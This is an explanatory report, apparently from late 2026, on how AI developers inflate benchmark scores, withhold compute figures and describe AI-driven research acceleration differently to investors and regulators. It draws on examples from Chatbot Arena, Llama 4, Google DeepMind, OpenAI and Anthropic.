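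The website The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophes in its IPO filing as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, because securities law treats losing money as the worst thing that can happen to an investor. This was largely right. For example, Anthropic warned that models outpacing its safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". But it also warned plainly of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus is written for shareholders, and calls for a second one that covers the risks to everyone else.

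### How developers inflate benchmark scores

A developer can inflate its benchmark results without falsifying any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The study covered about 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

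"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that a few large companies could privately test several versions of a model on the leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. To see how much luck affects the ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

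With enough versions, this luck adds up. If 27 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points, the best of them would score about 20 points too high on average. Under the rating formula, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) ≈ 53%

of the votes instead of 50%. The difference is small, but it can move a model up several places when the leading models are close together. A lab that repeats a dangerous-capability test until its model gets a low score benefits from luck in the same way, only in the other direction.

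The large companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to train models that its voters would like. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed some of the figures and argued that private testing was fair because any developer could request it. Open access addresses the complaint about unequal treatment, but choosing the best of many results would still inflate the ratings if every developer did it.

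Llama 4 became the best-known example of selective reporting. Meta advertised a rating of 1,417 for its Maverick model, which put it second on the leaderboard. The announcement noted in small print that Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The public could not download that version, and the one they could download later ranked 32nd. Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had recently left the company and disagreed with its direction, but few people were in a better position to know what the team had done.

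Selective comparison can also flatter a model that really is good. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it published a chart of 19 tests, and Argon came first alone on 13 of them, according to *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. Google had produced ten of Argon's 19 scores itself, and the chart left out a rival that was only 1.9 points behind on an independent index. Google's progress was still real. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model 53 points on the company's own index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class.

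Stanford HAI's 2026 report warns more generally that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". It also found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while few report consistently on safety and fairness. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because testers may use different prompts or tools. But if the differences were all honest, the developer's figure should sometimes be the less flattering one. For Llama 4 and the private Arena versions, the published figure was the more flattering one.

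### What developers publish and what they withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a broader comparison. It gives developers points for disclosing information on 100 items, ranging from training data to a model's effects on society. A developer gets the point for disclosing its training compute whether the figure is high or low.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that most flagship models had gone through extensive capability tests and that companies tended to publish the results. Companies were least open about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. The published results were also hard to check, because companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat a test, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. These gaps would make it easier for a developer to exaggerate its models' capabilities.

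Part of the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 came from new criteria and new companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter and added four companies, which did poorly. xAI and Midjourney got 14 points each, Alibaba 26 and DeepSeek 32. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Two of the nine returning companies, IBM and Writer, improved considerably.

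Some of the decline still looks real. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The researchers think the largest American developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses were much more open about how they built their models, scoring about five times as many points on those questions, on average, as the rest. Business customers may ask for such details before they sign a contract. But these companies also tend to build smaller models, so they have fewer secrets to protect and are less likely to be near a compute threshold. The index cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show that anyone withholds compute figures to make them seem low.

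### Which direction for which claim

| Type of claim | Investors, customers and recruits | Regulators | What the evidence mostly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Reward high scores | May reward low scores if a developer wants an exemption | Inflation |
| Training compute | Reward either a huge run or a cheap one | Give a reason for a low figure just above a threshold | Silence |
| Dangerous capability | May take it as a sign of power, or as a liability | Can require costly safeguards | Both cautious and low findings |
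| Internal research progress | Reward signs that a lab is speeding up | May see a reason to intervene | Wording that varies with the audience |

Overclaiming clearly prevails in benchmark scores. Nearly every customer sees them, a better score helps the developer immediately, and the developer can choose among dozens of tests. A developer has reason to score poorly on a general benchmark only in unusual situations, such as when it wants to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk.

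The rewards for overstating compute are less consistent. A large total once suggested a powerful model, but since DeepSeek's success, a small one can suggest clever engineering. Neither claim helps much if publishing the figure also gives rivals useful information. Many developers are therefore best off not publishing a figure, even if no law uses a compute threshold.

The incentives are most mixed for dangerous capabilities, because the same skill can be both a product and a hazard. A model that finds security flaws is valuable to a company defending its software and to a criminal attacking it. Judging by OpenAI's rating of Astra and Anthropic's old commitment to pause, the burden of the safeguards probably matters more than the audience in determining which pressure prevails.

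Progress in automating AI research is even harder to place in one category. Investors may pay for it because a lab whose AI builds better AI could leave its competitors behind. Regulators may fear it for the same reason. The ways of measuring this progress are also new, so a developer has considerable freedom in how it describes its results.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research. In November, its chief called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The two statements covered roughly the same period and some of the same models.

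The October statement appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in an assessment of the risks from automated AI research. The assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

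On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had run Google DeepMind since August. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term usually suggests a loop in which each AI system builds a better successor.

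Differences in **definition** explain much of the conflict. In the interview, the term apparently had a modest meaning. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, the Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) describes it as AI helping with programming, experiments and the analysis of test results, after which the improved model helps in the next round. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop could run by itself. This account is close to the October finding that AI was automating some components of research.

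The two statements also use different comparisons. Anthropic's trigger for automated research allows for the possibility that AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. In that case, a manager could fairly call AI a major factor even though the lab's capability index shows no acceleration.

This does not fully reconcile the two accounts, because they also differ on what caused the progress. In October, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually good score to compute and investment. In November, Kavukcuoglu emphasized AI's contribution. Both can be true, since progress has several causes, but someone who read only the first account would get a very different idea of what was happening at the lab than someone who read only the second.

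**Timing** may explain part of the difference, if AI's contribution grew sharply in between, but there is little evidence that it did. Google released Argon on 13 October and three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by 18 November. The October report could not have covered the whole series, and the quick releases may have changed Kavukcuoglu's view. But six weeks is a short time, and the lab must have begun work on the later models before the report came out. The models may also be variants of the same underlying model, which a company can release quickly without a research breakthrough.

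Audience is the explanation that best fits the difference in emphasis. Regulators and safety researchers read a safety report to find out whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and a finding of rapid acceleration would have raised awkward questions. Readers of the Financial Times include investors, customers and possible recruits, and people had been saying for much of the year that Google was falling behind. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu promoted Google's chips and data centres. He also said that Neon had set records for daily use in two Google products, according to 羅, but gave no number of users.

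Kavukcuoglu may simply have answered the interviewer's question, and he also stressed that people would keep overseeing the process. There is no evidence that either statement was false. Most likely, self-improvement was defined loosely enough for both to be true, and each version suited its audience.

Google DeepMind could settle much of this by repeating the October analysis for the newer models. Its capability index would show whether progress had departed from the old trend. The company could also estimate how long a typical improvement would have taken without AI agents. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. If that share is large and the trend is still steady, both accounts would be well supported.

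### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set itself this deadline a year earlier, and it wrote the definition and made the measurements, so it had an obvious interest in the result.

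OpenAI reports that AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, but this does not mean that research output quadrupled. If an agent's day were worth a tenth of a researcher's, the agents would add only 31% to the researchers' effort. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because research also depends on computing power and on tasks that AI cannot yet do.

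The success rates are more informative but also have limits. An AI system judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 40, and have unclear outcomes on the other 20. The published success rate would be 50%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the six months before the report, people had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern may need that much help too, so OpenAI's description is defensible, but a reader who saw only the headline might imagine a more independent system.

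A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI published both figures, when it could have quoted only the 79% to impress investors or only the 25% to calm regulators, and this makes its account more credible than either figure would be alone.

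Anthropic's best-known figures, from June 2026, measure output. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Even a genuine eightfold gain in programming would speed up research much less. If programming took 30% of researchers' time and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same, a project would take

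0.7 + 0.3/8 ≈ 74%

as long as before, so the lab would work about 36% faster. If the lab also had to wait for experiments to run, the gain would be smaller. Anthropic's eightfold increase and Google DeepMind's lack of significant acceleration may therefore describe less different situations than they seem to.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their figures alongside warnings. Anthropic asked for the option of pausing AI development worldwide in the same week that it filed confidentially to go public, and the Miami Herald thought the timing complicated its message. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's measurements appeared on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement had become OpenAI's "new AGI", a grand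 goal to organise its announcements around.

A high figure for research automation can serve as both a warning and an advertisement, but the company would have to choose between its audiences if the figure led to safeguards or delays. OpenAI wants the law to require every leading developer to publish its progress towards self-improving AI. Amodei has proposed a waiting period for models much stronger than their predecessors. If lawmakers also imposed a waiting period above a certain level of automation, developers would have a new reason to keep the figure low.
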